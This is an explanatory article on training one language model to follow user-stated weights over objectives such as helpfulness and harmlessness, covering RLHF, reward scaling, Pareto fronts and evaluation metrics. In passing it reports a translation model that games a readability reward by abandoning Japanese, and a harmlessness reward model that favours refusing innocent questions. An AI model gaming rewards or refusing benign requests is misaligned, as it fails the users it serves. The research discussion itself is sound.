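# Training one language model to follow many user preference profiles

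## The task: one model that follows many stated preferences

A preference-conditioned language model is a single model that takes a prompt and a statement of what the user values, and fits its answer to both. Developers usually tune a chat model to the same compromise between qualities such as helpfulness, harmlessness and brevity for every user. With a conditioned model, users can choose their own compromise and change it from one request to the next without retraining.

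One user might want a full answer to "What are some animals i can hunt for fun?", while someone running a school chatbot might prefer that it avoid the subject. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, put this question to a 7-billion-parameter model they had trained to take two weights as input, one for harmlessness and one for helpfulness. With all the weight on helpfulness, the model listed animals including deer, ducks, rabbits, elk and bear. With the weight split evenly, it gave a similar list and told the user to check local laws and get the proper licences. With all the weight on harmlessness, it refused to answer. The model's parameters stayed the same, and only the weights placed before the question changed.

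The qualities can also be technical. In an example from *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026), a user asks to buy two cinema tickets, and the weights cover correctness, format and length. When most of the weight is on correctness, the model calls the ticket-buying tool with all the required details. When most of it is on format, the model makes a well-formed call to the wrong tool, one that looks up show times. Users can therefore get a worse answer if they give too much weight to the wrong quality.

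### Policies, reward models and the KL penalty

The word "policy" comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and reward. A language model's policy $\pi(y \mid x)$ assigns a probability to each possible response $y$ to a prompt $x$. A preference-conditioned policy $\pi(y \mid x, w)$ also takes a preference $w$ as input, so the probabilities of responses to the same prompt can change with $w$.

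Training requires numerical scores for responses. Each quality that developers want to improve is an objective, and a reward model scores responses on it. To build a reward model, developers show people two responses, $y_1$ and $y_2$, to the same prompt $x$ and record which they prefer. They then fit scores $r(x,y)$ under the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ is $\sigma(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. If one response scores one point higher than the other, people should prefer it about 73% of the time.

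A reward model only approximates a person's preferences. In *One Model for All*, He, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked their conditioned model how to get close to a crocodile safely, weighting humour and helpfulness equally. It recommended enchantments and leather armour. They count this among their successful cases, but a user who wanted usable advice with a joke in it would probably disagree.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard way to improve a language model with a reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes three phases. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on good example answers. They then collect comparisons and fit the reward model to them. Finally, they have the language model generate responses and adjust it to make high-scoring ones more likely. The gains can be large. In *Training language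 models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), human raters preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with RLHF to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

Developers do not let the policy chase reward freely. They subtract a penalty, $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the policy and a reference model, which is normally the model as it stood before the reinforcement learning began:

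$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

The divergence is zero when the two models give identical probabilities and grows as their probabilities differ more. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves variety, because maximizing reward alone could lead the policy to produce a single high-scoring answer.

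Three training algorithms recur in this field:

- PPO (proximal policy optimisation) samples responses from the current policy, estimates how far each one beat expectations, and raises or lowers its probability accordingly. It also clips the update, so that a response stops pushing once its probability has moved outside a narrow band, often 0.8 to 1.2 times the old value.
- GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) samples several responses to the same prompt and judges each against the group's average. This removes the need for the extra network that PPO trains to predict the expected reward.
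- DPO (direct preference optimisation), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, trains on the human comparisons themselves, with no separate reward model and no sampling during training. Its loss widens the gap between the preferred and the rejected response, with both probabilities measured relative to the reference model.

### The training goal and its ideal solution

The preference vector $w$ holds one non-negative weight per objective, and the weights sum to 1. The weighted reward of a response is the sum of its objective scores, each multiplied by its weight: $w \cdot r(x,y) = \sum_m w_m r_m(x,y)$. Training looks for the parameters $\theta$ that solve

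$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,w}\Big[\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, w)}\big[w \cdot r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, w) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big) \Big]$$

The outer average is over prompts and preference vectors, with the vectors drawn from a distribution the developer chooses. In a typical step, the training program draws a prompt and a $w$, generates a response under that $w$, scores it on every objective, sums the scores using the weights in $w$, and updates the model. The only difference in ordinary RLHF is that $w$ is fixed, so the input doesn't need to include it.

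Wang, Kidambi and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Language Policy*, write the same goal as $(1-\alpha)$ times the weighted reward minus $\alpha$ times the KL divergence, which is equivalent to setting $\beta = \alpha/(1-\alpha)$. They also let the user set $\alpha$ alongside $w$, making distance from the reference model one more preference.

The best possible policy has an exact formula. The goal is an average over separate pairs of prompt and preference, so a model of unlimited flexibility could solve each pair independently. Fix one prompt and one $w$. The quantity to maximise is

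$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[w \cdot r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right] = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{\,w \cdot r(x,y)/\beta}}\right]$$

The right-hand side simply moves the weighted reward inside the logarithm. The denominator there is not yet a probability distribution, because it need not sum to 1 over all responses. Call its sum $Z(x,w)$, divide by it, and call the result $\pi^*$. The expression becomes $-\beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) + \beta \log Z(x,w)$. The last term does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is never below zero and reaches zero only when the two distributions match. The maximum is therefore at $\pi = \pi^*$:

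$$\pi^*(y \mid x, w) = \frac{1}{Z(x,w)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{w \cdot r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Rafailov and colleagues derive this formula for a single reward, and Lee and colleagues state it for the weighted one. The formula multiplies the reference model's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the weighted reward, then divides by $Z$ to rescale the result. DPO inverts the formula to get a reward from the ratio between the policy's probability and the reference model's. $Z$ is hard to compute, but it cancels when DPO compares two responses to the same prompt.

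For example, suppose a prompt has two possible responses, and the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5. Response A scores (2, 0) on two objectives and response B scores (0, 2), with $\beta = 1$. For a user with $w = (0.8, 0.2)$, A's weighted reward is 1.6 and B's is 0.4. The equal reference probabilities cancel, so the formula gives A a probability of $e^{1.6}/(e^{1.6}+e^{0.4}) = 4.95/6.44$, or about 0.77. For a user with $w = (0.2, 0.8)$, the rewards swap and A's probability is about 0.23.

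The penalty matters as much as the weights here. The first user would get A 99.8% of the time with $\beta = 0.2$, but only 56% of the time with $\beta = 5$. A heavy penalty alone can leave the answers nearly unchanged, whatever preferences the user states.

In the same example, a model loses little by ignoring the preference. If training draws the two preference vectors equally often, a policy that keeps the reference model's even split earns an average weighted reward of 1 and incurs no penalty. The ideal conditioned policy earns 1.32 minus a penalty of 0.15, or 1.17. Training has to find that 0.17 advantage through noisy scores, which is probably one reason conditioned models sometimes collapse and give much the same answers for every stated preference.

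Real models fall short of $\pi^*$ because one set of parameters has to work for every $w$. Lee and colleagues split the loss of raw weighted reward into two parts. The first comes from sharing a single model and from ordinary training error. The second comes from the KL penalty and shrinks as $\beta$ shrinks. This second part is just as large for specialists (models trained for one fixed preference vector) when they use the same $\beta$, rewards and reference model.

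### The Pareto front and the limit of weighted sums

One policy dominates another if its average score is at least as high on every objective and higher on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of score combinations that no available policy dominates. Any move along the front that raises the score on one objective lowers it on at least one other.

Without the KL penalty, a policy that maximises the weighted reward with every weight above zero must lie on the front, since any policy that dominated it would have a higher weighted reward. If a weight is zero, the maximising policy may not lie on the front. For example, at $w = (1, 0)$, responses scoring (1, 0) and (1, 0.5) tie, although the second is better.

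However, some points on the front do not win under any weights. Wang and colleagues give an example with two extreme responses and a balanced one at (0.75, 0.75). The balanced response wins for a user who weights the two objectives about equally, but it would stop winning if its scores dropped far enough.

| Response | Scores | $w=(0.8, 0.2)$ | $w=(0.5, 0.5)$ | $w=(0.2, 0.8)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
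| Extreme A | (1, 0) | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Extreme B | (0, 1) | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Balanced, as in Wang and colleagues | (0.75, 0.75) | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Balanced, weaker | (0.4, 0.4) | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

If the only possible responses are A, B and the weaker balanced one, neither A nor B dominates the balanced response, because each scores zero on one objective. But the balanced response has a weighted reward of 0.4 for every $w$, while the better of A and B always earns at least 0.5, since one of the two weights must be at least one half. A user who would be happy with 0.4 on both objectives and can't accept a zero on either therefore has no way to express this preference through weights. The KL penalty reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. With equal reference probabilities and $w = (0.5, 0.5)$, the weaker balanced response appears 31% of the time at $\beta = 1$ and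 16% at $\beta = 0.1$, and it is never the most likely answer.

However, a policy that tosses a coin between A and B has average scores of (0.5, 0.5), which beats the balanced response's (0.4, 0.4) on both objectives. Judged by averages, the balanced response is therefore not on the front, and the weighted sum misses nothing by excluding it. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) reports that, in general, once policies may randomise, mixtures of the policies that are optimal under some weight vector are enough to build the whole front. The weights still do not always determine which mixture to use. For example, at $w = (0.5, 0.5)$, A, B and every mixture of them score exactly 0.5.

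Whether averages are the right thing to judge by depends on the user. Hayes and colleagues contrast a commuter with a flexible employer, for whom early days make up for late ones, with a patient who gets one chance to choose a treatment. Someone who reads a single answer from a chatbot seems closer to the patient. The coin toss gives that person one extreme or the other, and never the balance that the averages suggest. (The distinction disappears for users whose preferences really are a weighted sum. It matters for those with, say, a minimum they need on each objective.)

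An experiment by He and colleagues shows the limit in a trained system. A simulated fisherman has 200 steps and can use each one to fish or gather wood, with a 50% chance of success at either. The average catch and the average wood pile therefore add up to about 100 at best, and the Pareto front is a straight line. He and colleagues trained policies with PPO on the weighted reward, at wood weights from 0.1 to 0.9, and one objective tended to crowd out the other. This is the correct result for the weighted reward, because if wood is worth even slightly more than fish, every step should go to wood. He and colleagues nevertheless present it as a failure to follow the preference. The weights set how much each unit of fish or wood is worth, so a user who reads "80% wood" as a share of the output will be surprised. He and colleagues propose adding a second term to the goal, which pulls the scores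 towards the stated proportions.

### From one training run per preference to one model

Researchers in multi-objective reinforcement learning worked on these ideas before chatbots, studying problems such as running a reservoir, where irrigation, flood safety and power generation conflict. The simplest approach picks a set of weight vectors and trains one policy for each, which *gTLO* (2022) classes as an "outer loop" method. The alternative is to train one policy that takes the weights as an input. Lee and colleagues trace that idea back to at least 2011, and Yang, Sun and Narasimhan (2019), in *A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation*, trained a single network to act well under any linear preference. *PD-MORL* (2022) extended the single-network approach to continuous robot control. One advantage, as Hayes and colleagues point out, is that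 a system prepared for many preferences can switch at once when people change their minds.

Methods for language models developed in much the same sequence. The direct extension of RLHF trains one model per preference vector, so the compute required grows with every vector added. Lee and colleagues needed eleven runs and about 102 GPU-hours to cover eleven settings of two objectives with a 7-billion-parameter model. Training one specialist per objective and merging the specialists on request takes less compute. Single models conditioned on preferences appeared from 2023 on, beginning with SteerLM, which takes target scores in the prompt. Rewards-in-Context, Panacea and Conditional Language Policy followed in 2024, and models from He and colleagues and from Lee and colleagues followed in 2026. Other work replaces the numbers with a written profile of the user.

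Even in the older field, some researchers choose not to condition a single policy. C-MORL, a 2025 method that Lee and colleagues cite, trains a population of policies because its developers expect a single conditioned one to scale poorly as the number of inputs and objectives grows. Lee and colleagues reply that a language model already has some of the needed ability, since it changes its behaviour when a prompt states a preference. Their own results suggest that this ability is small, at least in Llama 2, the 2023 model they used. Without training on the rewards, its answers barely changed with the weights in the prompt. A policy trained on one pair of objectives covered a range four to five times as wide, even on a pair it had not trained on.

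## Setting the objectives and the form in which preferences are stated

### Checking that the objectives conflict

A stated preference matters only if raising one objective costs something on another. Otherwise one set of answers would suit everybody.

Before training, developers can check whether two objectives conflict. They generate answers with the starting model, score every answer with both objectives' reward models, and count how often the two scores put a pair of answers in the same order. Unrelated scores agree about 50% of the time. Lower agreement suggests conflict, and higher agreement means the objectives tend to rise together.

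Lee and colleagues ran this check on the objectives for MAESTRO, their conditioned model. HH-RLHF and BeaverTails contain questions to an assistant, and TL;DR contains Reddit posts to summarise.

| Data | Objectives | Agreement | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Harmlessness, helpfulness | 26.0% | −0.652 |
| BeaverTails | Harmlessness, helpfulness | 26.1% | −0.657 |
| BeaverTails | Humour, helpfulness | 35.6% | −0.431 |
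| HH-RLHF | Humour, helpfulness | 38.3% | −0.351 |
| TL;DR | Summary quality, faithfulness | 43.6% | −0.191 |
| TL;DR, another quality model | Summary quality, faithfulness | 43.8% | −0.185 |

The assistant objectives clearly conflict, while the summary scores are nearly independent. On summaries, other settings dominated many of MAESTRO's settings. With the second quality model, MAESTRO gave nearly identical summaries for every preference, and even specialists differed only slightly. Lee and colleagues conclude that nearly independent objectives involve little trade-off.

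That explanation is probably incomplete. Suppose the two scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and correlation $\rho$. The ideal policy $\pi^*$ then has average scores of $(w_1 + \rho w_2,\; w_2 + \rho w_1)/\beta$, so moving all the weight from one objective to the other changes each average by $(1-\rho)/\beta$. This change is $1.65/\beta$ at a correlation of −0.65 and still $1/\beta$ at zero. The KL penalty limits how far the policy can move, so moving toward one objective leaves less room to move toward the other, even when the two are uncorrelated. Something else must have narrowed the range on summaries, perhaps that short texts leave little room to vary. When agreement is near 50%, developers could train two specialist models with opposite weights and see whether they differ before training a conditioned model.

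The reward models also conflict with each other, and they may not measure what the objectives' names suggest. Lee and colleagues score humour with a classifier that favours brief, casual replies over long explanations, so part of the conflict between humour and helpfulness is about length. Their harmlessness model for HH-RLHF gave high scores to refusals of innocent questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. A user who asks that system for 100% harmlessness may get these refusals too. A different harmlessness model, which they had kept out of training, penalised the same refusals.

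### Four forms of stated preference

| Form | Example | What the user must know | What the model must learn | What users can misread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative weights | 80% helpful, 20% harmless | How much each objective matters relative to the others | Which answers earn the highest weighted reward | 80% as a level, or as a share of the answer |
| Target scores | Helpfulness 4, harmlessness 3 | Which combinations of scores are reachable | What answers with those scores look like | A target as a guarantee |
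| Direction in score space | 14° from the helpfulness axis | Relative importance, and which scores should fall | Which answers lie furthest in that direction | The direction as a distance |
| Plain text | "Keep it short, but never skip a safety warning" | What they want, in words | What the words imply for each objective | Words such as "short" as exact limits |

MAESTRO takes weights in a sentence such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful." As in the fishing example, the weights set only how much each point of harmlessness or helpfulness counts, even though the sentence reads like a request for a level of harmlessness.

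Target scores, the form that SteerLM and Rewards-in-Context use, can express preferences that weights cannot. The user in the earlier example who would accept 0.4 on both objectives, but not a zero on either, can ask for (0.4, 0.4). However, Lee and colleagues point out that setting targets requires knowing the range of each reward. Reward-model scores have no natural units. If a user asks for 5 when the best answers score 3, or for top scores on two conflicting objectives, the request falls outside the model's training data and the answer is unpredictable.

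A direction is a vector $v$ of length 1. Dividing the weights $w$ by their length gives a direction, $v = w/\lVert w \rVert$, so (0.8, 0.2) becomes about (0.97, 0.24), which ranks responses in the same order. Unlike a weight, a component of $v$ can be negative, so a user can ask for less of something, such as verbosity, without a separate reward for brevity. The conversion also multiplies the weighted reward by 1.21 for (0.8, 0.2) and by 1.41 for (0.5, 0.5). If $\beta$ stays the same, the policy for users with balanced preferences therefore moves further from the reference model than it would under plain weights. Directional preference alignment, a 2024 method, uses such directions to select the responses it trains on, as Karouzos and Aletras (2026) note in *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters*.

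Plain text takes the least effort from the user and can include conditions and exceptions. But it comes with no score, so to train on "never skip a safety warning", developers need some way to judge whether each answer complied. Text and numbers can also be used together. After the percentages, MAESTRO's prompt describes each objective, for example "avoid harmful, unsafe, or unethical content" for harmlessness. When Lee and colleagues removed the descriptions, the model covered less of the extremes, especially for humour and helpfulness.

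### Putting the scores on one scale

A preference for "80% helpful" is well defined only if a point of helpfulness is comparable to a point of harmlessness. Suppose a model writes four responses to a prompt, and a user weights helpfulness at 0.8 and harmlessness at 0.2. The last column applies these weights to standardised scores, calculated by subtracting each objective's mean over the four responses and dividing by its standard deviation.

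| Response | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Weighted sum, raw | Weighted sum, standardised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 8 | 1.68 | −0.80 |
| B | 0.2 | 6 | 1.36 | −0.27 |
| C | 0.3 | 4 | 1.04 | 0.27 |
| D | 0.4 | 2 | 0.72 | 0.80 |

On raw scores, training pushes the model towards A, the least helpful response. Harmlessness varies by 6 points and helpfulness by only 0.3, so D comes first only if the user puts more than 95% of the weight on helpfulness. With standardised scores, a weight of 80% is enough for D to come first.

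GRPO standardises rewards only after adding them together, which leaves the order of the responses unchanged. In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) worked out how much each reward then counts. If the rewards are uncorrelated, the correlation between a reward and GRPO's training signal is the reward's standard deviation divided by that of the sum. For two rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98, so the model barely learns from the first. Standardising each reward before adding them makes both correlations 0.71.

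They also trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to translate English into easily readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. Under GRPO the model avoided difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese. It translated one sentence as "Over the past ten years, our lives have changed a lot because of technology", which scored 0.99 for readability. A GPT-4o-mini judge preferred the GRPO model to the untrained one only 35.6% of the time, but preferred the model trained with each reward standardised separately 68.8% of the time. The untrained model's average scores, 0.65 for accuracy and 0.67 for readability, gave no sign of the problem, because it depends on how much each score varies between responses to the same prompt.

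The problem also arises with DPO. Lee and colleagues describe an online version that generates two responses and labels the one with the higher weighted reward as preferred. Unless the rewards share a scale, the one that varies most determines the label.

Developers have three main remedies. If they know the lowest and highest values of each reward, they can rescale it to run from 0 to 1:

$$\tilde r_m = \frac{r_m - r_m^{\min}}{r_m^{\max} - r_m^{\min}}$$

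The bounds have to match the range of scores the model's responses actually get. In the example, with bounds of 0 to 1 for helpfulness and 0 to 10 for harmlessness, D ranks first with 0.36, compared with 0.24 for A. If the upper bound for helpfulness were 5 and no response scored close to it, A would rank first again with 0.18, compared with 0.10 for D.

Standardising within a group of responses needs no bounds. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, sample $G$ responses to a prompt and compute, for response $j$ and objective $m$,

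$$A_m^{(j)} = \frac{r_m^{(j)} - \mathrm{mean}\big(r_m^{(1)},\dots,r_m^{(G)}\big)}{\mathrm{std}\big(r_m^{(1)},\dots,r_m^{(G)}\big)}, \qquad A^{(j)} = \sum_m w_m A_m^{(j)}$$

GDPO then standardises $A^{(j)}$ again over the whole training batch so that the signal doesn't grow with the number of rewards. Multiplying a reward by a positive constant, or adding a constant to it, doesn't change the signal. GDPO also keeps distinctions that GRPO loses. Suppose there are two pass-or-fail rewards and two responses, one of which fails both. GRPO gives the other response a signal of 0.71 whether it passes one or both. Before standardising over the batch, GDPO gives it 0.71 for passing one and 1.41 for passing both.

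Standardising scores within each prompt makes tiny differences count as much as large ones. Helpfulness scores of 0.400, 0.401, 0.402 and 0.403 standardise to the same values as 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, although the differences between the first four may be noise. The amount of raw reward that one standardised point represents also changes from prompt to prompt. As Karouzos and Aletras note, training then need not maximise any fixed weighted sum of the raw rewards, so $\pi^*$ no longer describes its target exactly.

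Ranks discard the size of the gaps altogether. Lee and colleagues use a smoothed rank within a batch of $B$ responses:

$$\tilde r_m^{(j)} = \frac{1}{B-1} \sum_{j' \neq j} \sigma\!\left(\tau\,(r_m^{(j)} - r_m^{(j')})\right)$$

As $\tau$ grows, this approaches the fraction of the other responses that $j$ beats. True ranks put D first in the example, with 0.8 against 0.2. But the smoothed version still depends on scale. At $\tau = 1$, the setting Lee and colleagues use, A still comes first, with 0.55 against 0.45, because helpfulness gaps of 0.1 to 0.3 barely change the sigmoid's value. They use the ranks only to choose which preferences to train on, and results changed little when they tried values of $\tau$ from 0.5 to 5 or rescaled with known bounds instead. They train the policy on raw rewards, so MAESTRO's percentages are weights on raw scores.

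*CorrGRPO* (2026) addresses a narrower problem. In its worked example with three rewards, one reward accounts for 91% of the variance that sets GRPO's divisor. The method builds the divisor from correlations instead, but it keeps the raw sum in the numerator, so response A would still rank first in the four-response example.

### Testing whether standardisation helps

Karouzos and Aletras trained LambdaMix, a conditioned model with one adapter per objective, with and without standardising each reward over the eight responses to a prompt. Both versions kept the batch step. The table shows hypervolume, the area of score combinations that a model's settings match or beat.

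| Task | Model | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness and harmlessness | Olmo 3 7B | 0.703 | 0.763 |
| | Qwen3-4B | 0.768 | 0.791 |
| | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.848 | 0.874 |
| | Qwen3.6-27B | 0.827 | 0.855 |
| Maths with instructions | Olmo 3 7B | 0.514 | 0.529 |
| | Qwen3-4B | 0.737 | 0.656 |
| | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.759 | 0.810 |
| | Qwen3.6-27B | 0.898 | 0.890 |
| Rewriting comments | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.438 | 0.386 |
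| | Qwen3.6-27B | 0.455 | 0.446 |

Standardising the rewards helped all four models on helpfulness and harmlessness, where the scores come from learned reward models and have arbitrary units. It helped two models and hurt two on maths problems with instructions about format, length or wording. When the task was to rewrite comments to hide personal details while keeping the wording, it hurt both models tested. The maths rewards already ran from 0 to 1, and Karouzos and Aletras suggest that standardising gave too much weight to whichever reward varied less within a group.

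Hypervolume does not capture every effect of standardisation. On the rewriting task, five of the eleven preference settings for the 27-billion-parameter model produced the same pair of scores with standardisation, whereas all eleven differed without it. But standardisation removed three cases in which raising the weight on privacy lowered the privacy score. The smallest differences in the table may be noise, since the rewriting test has only 111 comments and the results do not show variation across repeated runs. Standardising seems a sensible default for learned reward models, but when rewards already share a range, it is worth testing both with and without it.

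Weights can fail to take effect even when the rewards share a scale. Liu, Dong and colleagues found that when one objective is much easier than the others, the model often concentrates on it whatever its weight. They get better results by making the easy reward conditional on the hard one. A response earns the easy reward, $r_k$, only if its score on the priority objective, $r_l$, reaches a threshold $t$, and otherwise earns zero for that objective. This sets the same order of priority for every user, so it suits correctness and format, where a well-formed wrong answer is of little use, better than a trade-off users are meant to set. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) extends GDPO by adjusting the weights during training according to how far the model has already mastered each objective. In a conditioned model, the weights used in training would then correspond less closely to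 the weights users state.

### Setting weights from the prompt

Many users will state no preference. Some systems infer one from a user's past choices. Others predict suitable weights for the objectives from the prompt alone, assuming that a medical question needs a different balance from a request for a limerick.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Orchestrator*, train a small network to do this. They take responses that people preferred in existing comparison data, score each with all $K$ reward models, and turn the scores into target weights with a softmax:

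$$w_k^* = \frac{\exp(r_k/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp(r_j/\tau)}$$

The network learns to predict these weights from the prompt. The reasoning is that people preferred the response because it struck a good balance, so its scores should show that balance.

The softmax weights also have the scale problem. Response D in the earlier example is the most helpful of the four, but at $\tau = 1$ its scores of 0.4 and 2 give helpfulness a weight of only 17%. When reward models are trained on comparisons, only score differences between responses to the same prompt affect training, so adding a constant to every helpfulness score leaves the reward model equally good but changes the softmax weights. A high harmlessness score may also just mean that the question was innocent.

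Liu, Xu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on four objectives, including truthfulness and helpfulness, and compared predicted weights for the objectives with fixed equal ones. Predicted weights raised the win rate from 44.2% to 63.5% on Arena-Hard, a benchmark judged by GPT-4o, and from 41.4% to 47.3% on AlpacaEval 2. But the equal-weights model was a weak baseline, since on Arena-Hard it did worse than the same model before any reinforcement learning (48.5%). The best rival method scored 62.0% on Arena-Hard, so the gain over good existing training is small.

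They also used the predicted weights to train a model that accepts stated weights. With harmlessness and helpfulness weighted equally, it scored 0.57 on harmlessness and 2.10 on helpfulness, against 0.34 and 2.00 for Rewards-in-Context, which drew its training preferences at random. The new model also takes weights where Rewards-in-Context takes target scores, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of using predicted weights. A theorem in the paper is meant to show that predicted weights beat fixed ones. As printed, it gives only a lower bound on how far each approach falls short of the best policy, which cannot show that either shortfall is small.

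*Meta-Aligner* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains the weight network and the policy together. The network produces weights for a prompt, the policy answers under them, and the reward models score the answers. The policy then trains on the top 70% of answers. The network learns to choose weights that make those answers more likely while staying close to the softmax of their reward scores. In tests with stated weights on a 4-billion-parameter model, the method gave better trade-offs than the competing methods between harmlessness and helpfulness, and between helpfulness and humour. On one pair of summary scores, it only matched Reward Soups, which merges specialist models.

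In an ablation by Xu and colleagues, the simpler approach of taking the weights directly from the softmax of reward scores made the model do worse than random weights did. The softmax temperature also changed the results on summaries considerably, which they attribute to differences in how the reward models' scores are spread. These findings make the softmax targets look fragile, but they do not refute Preference Orchestrator, which predicts weights from human-preferred responses rather than the model's own.

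Both papers measure success with reward models or GPT-4o, so neither tests whether users would have chosen the predicted weights. Two people who send the same prompt get the same weights, no matter how much their tastes differ.

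## Measuring the trade-offs and how well the model follows a preference

### The standard test

Developers usually test a model with two objectives by changing the preference vector from (0, 1) to (1, 0) in steps of 0.1, which gives eleven settings. At each setting the model answers the same held-out prompts, the reward models score every answer on both objectives, and the two average scores become one point on a graph. Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) ran this test in *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO* on MO-ODPO, a conditioned model trained with an online version of DPO. Karouzos and Aletras use much the same test, as do Lee and colleagues. The same step size gives 66 settings for three objectives and 1,001 for five. Lee and colleagues tested three objectives at only 13 settings, spread over the corners, edges and interior of the triangle of possible preference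 vectors.

Averages can hide exceptions in single answers. Karouzos and Aletras asked one LambdaMix model about manipulation techniques in marketing. As they lowered the weight on harmlessness from 1 to 0.5 to 0, the answer's harmlessness score fell from 10.6 to 5.8, then rose to 7.8. The same model's average score over 1,354 prompts never rose when the weight fell.

The graph shows how good the available trade-offs are and whether the stated preference controls which one the user gets. A model can do well in one respect and badly in the other.

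### Three models with the same hypervolume

Suppose three models each have three settings, with these average scores:

| Preference | Responsive | Backwards | Unresponsive |
|---|---|---|---|
| $w=(0,1)$ | (1, 4) | (4, 1) | (3, 3) |
| $w=(0.5,0.5)$ | (2, 3) | (2, 3) | (3, 3) |
| $w=(1,0)$ | (4, 1) | (1, 4) | (3, 3) |

The first model gives users what they ask for, the second gives them the opposite, and the third ignores their requests. The hypervolume from a reference point of (0, 0) is the area covered together by the rectangles that stretch from that point to each score pair. For the responsive model, this area splits into three vertical strips that add up to $1\times4 + 1\times3 + 2\times1 = 9$. For the unresponsive model, it is a single square of area $3\times3 = 9$.

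| Measure | Calculation | Responsive | Backwards | Unresponsive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypervolume | Area covered, from (0, 0) | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Non-dominated settings | Distinct score pairs that no other setting of the model dominates | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Span | Highest minus lowest score on an objective | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Mean pairwise distance | Average distance between two settings' score pairs | 2.83 | 2.83 | 0 |
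| Reversals | Steps at which an objective's weight rises and its score falls | 0 | 2 per objective | 0 |
| Kendall's tau | Agreement between requested and obtained order | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Inner product | Average of $w \cdot J(w)$ over the settings | 3.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Minimum scalarised return | Lowest $w \cdot J(w)$ | 2.5 | 1 | 3 |
| Preference gap | Highest minus lowest $w \cdot J(w)$ | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |

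Here $J(w)$ is the pair of average scores the model gets when the user states $w$. The first four measures do not use $w$, so they cannot distinguish the responsive model from the backwards one.

These measures need care even when they are used only to measure range. On the maths task, Karouzos and Aletras found that a method that routes between specialist adapters had an accuracy span of 0.767 with a 27-billion-parameter model, against 0.483 for LambdaMix. The extra range was at the low end of accuracy, and the routing method's hypervolume was smaller (0.823 against 0.890). The count of non-dominated settings ignores how much the settings differ. On helpfulness and harmlessness, LambdaMix and a method that merges specialists each had ten non-dominated settings out of eleven with the same base model, but LambdaMix's spans were 1.11 and 1.68, while the merged model's were 0.49 and 0.34. Mean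 pairwise distance reflects the size of the differences, but it also grows when some settings simply get worse.

### Measuring control

Eleven settings have ten steps between them, and about five would be reversals if the scores came in random order. With Olmo 3 7B as the base model, Karouzos and Aletras found no reversals for LambdaMix on helpfulness or harmlessness. Each of the other four conditioned methods had five or six reversals on each objective, so their scores followed the stated preference no better than chance.

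A low count can also mean that the score didn't change. In the comment-rewriting task, one of these methods had no reversals on the privacy score because the score was identical at all eleven settings. Small drops also count as much as large ones. Karouzos and Aletras count any fall of more than a millionth, so one more wrong answer on their 300 maths problems, which lowers the average by 0.003, is enough to count as a reversal. The number of reversals is therefore hard to interpret without the spans.

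Kendall's tau compares every pair of settings, not just neighbours. A pair is concordant if the requested and obtained orders agree, and discordant if they disagree. With $N_c$ concordant and $N_d$ discordant pairs among $n$ settings,

$$\tau = \frac{N_c - N_d}{n(n-1)/2}$$

To determine the obtained order, He and colleagues draw a line from a fixed reference point to each score pair and rank the settings by the line's angle. Their tau therefore measures the balance between the scores, not their levels. With the reference point at (0, 0), a move from (2, 4) to (1.5, 1.5) counts as a correct step towards the first objective, although both scores fell. Tau also does not depend on the distance between score pairs, so eleven settings with nearly identical scores still get a tau of 1 if they are in the right order.

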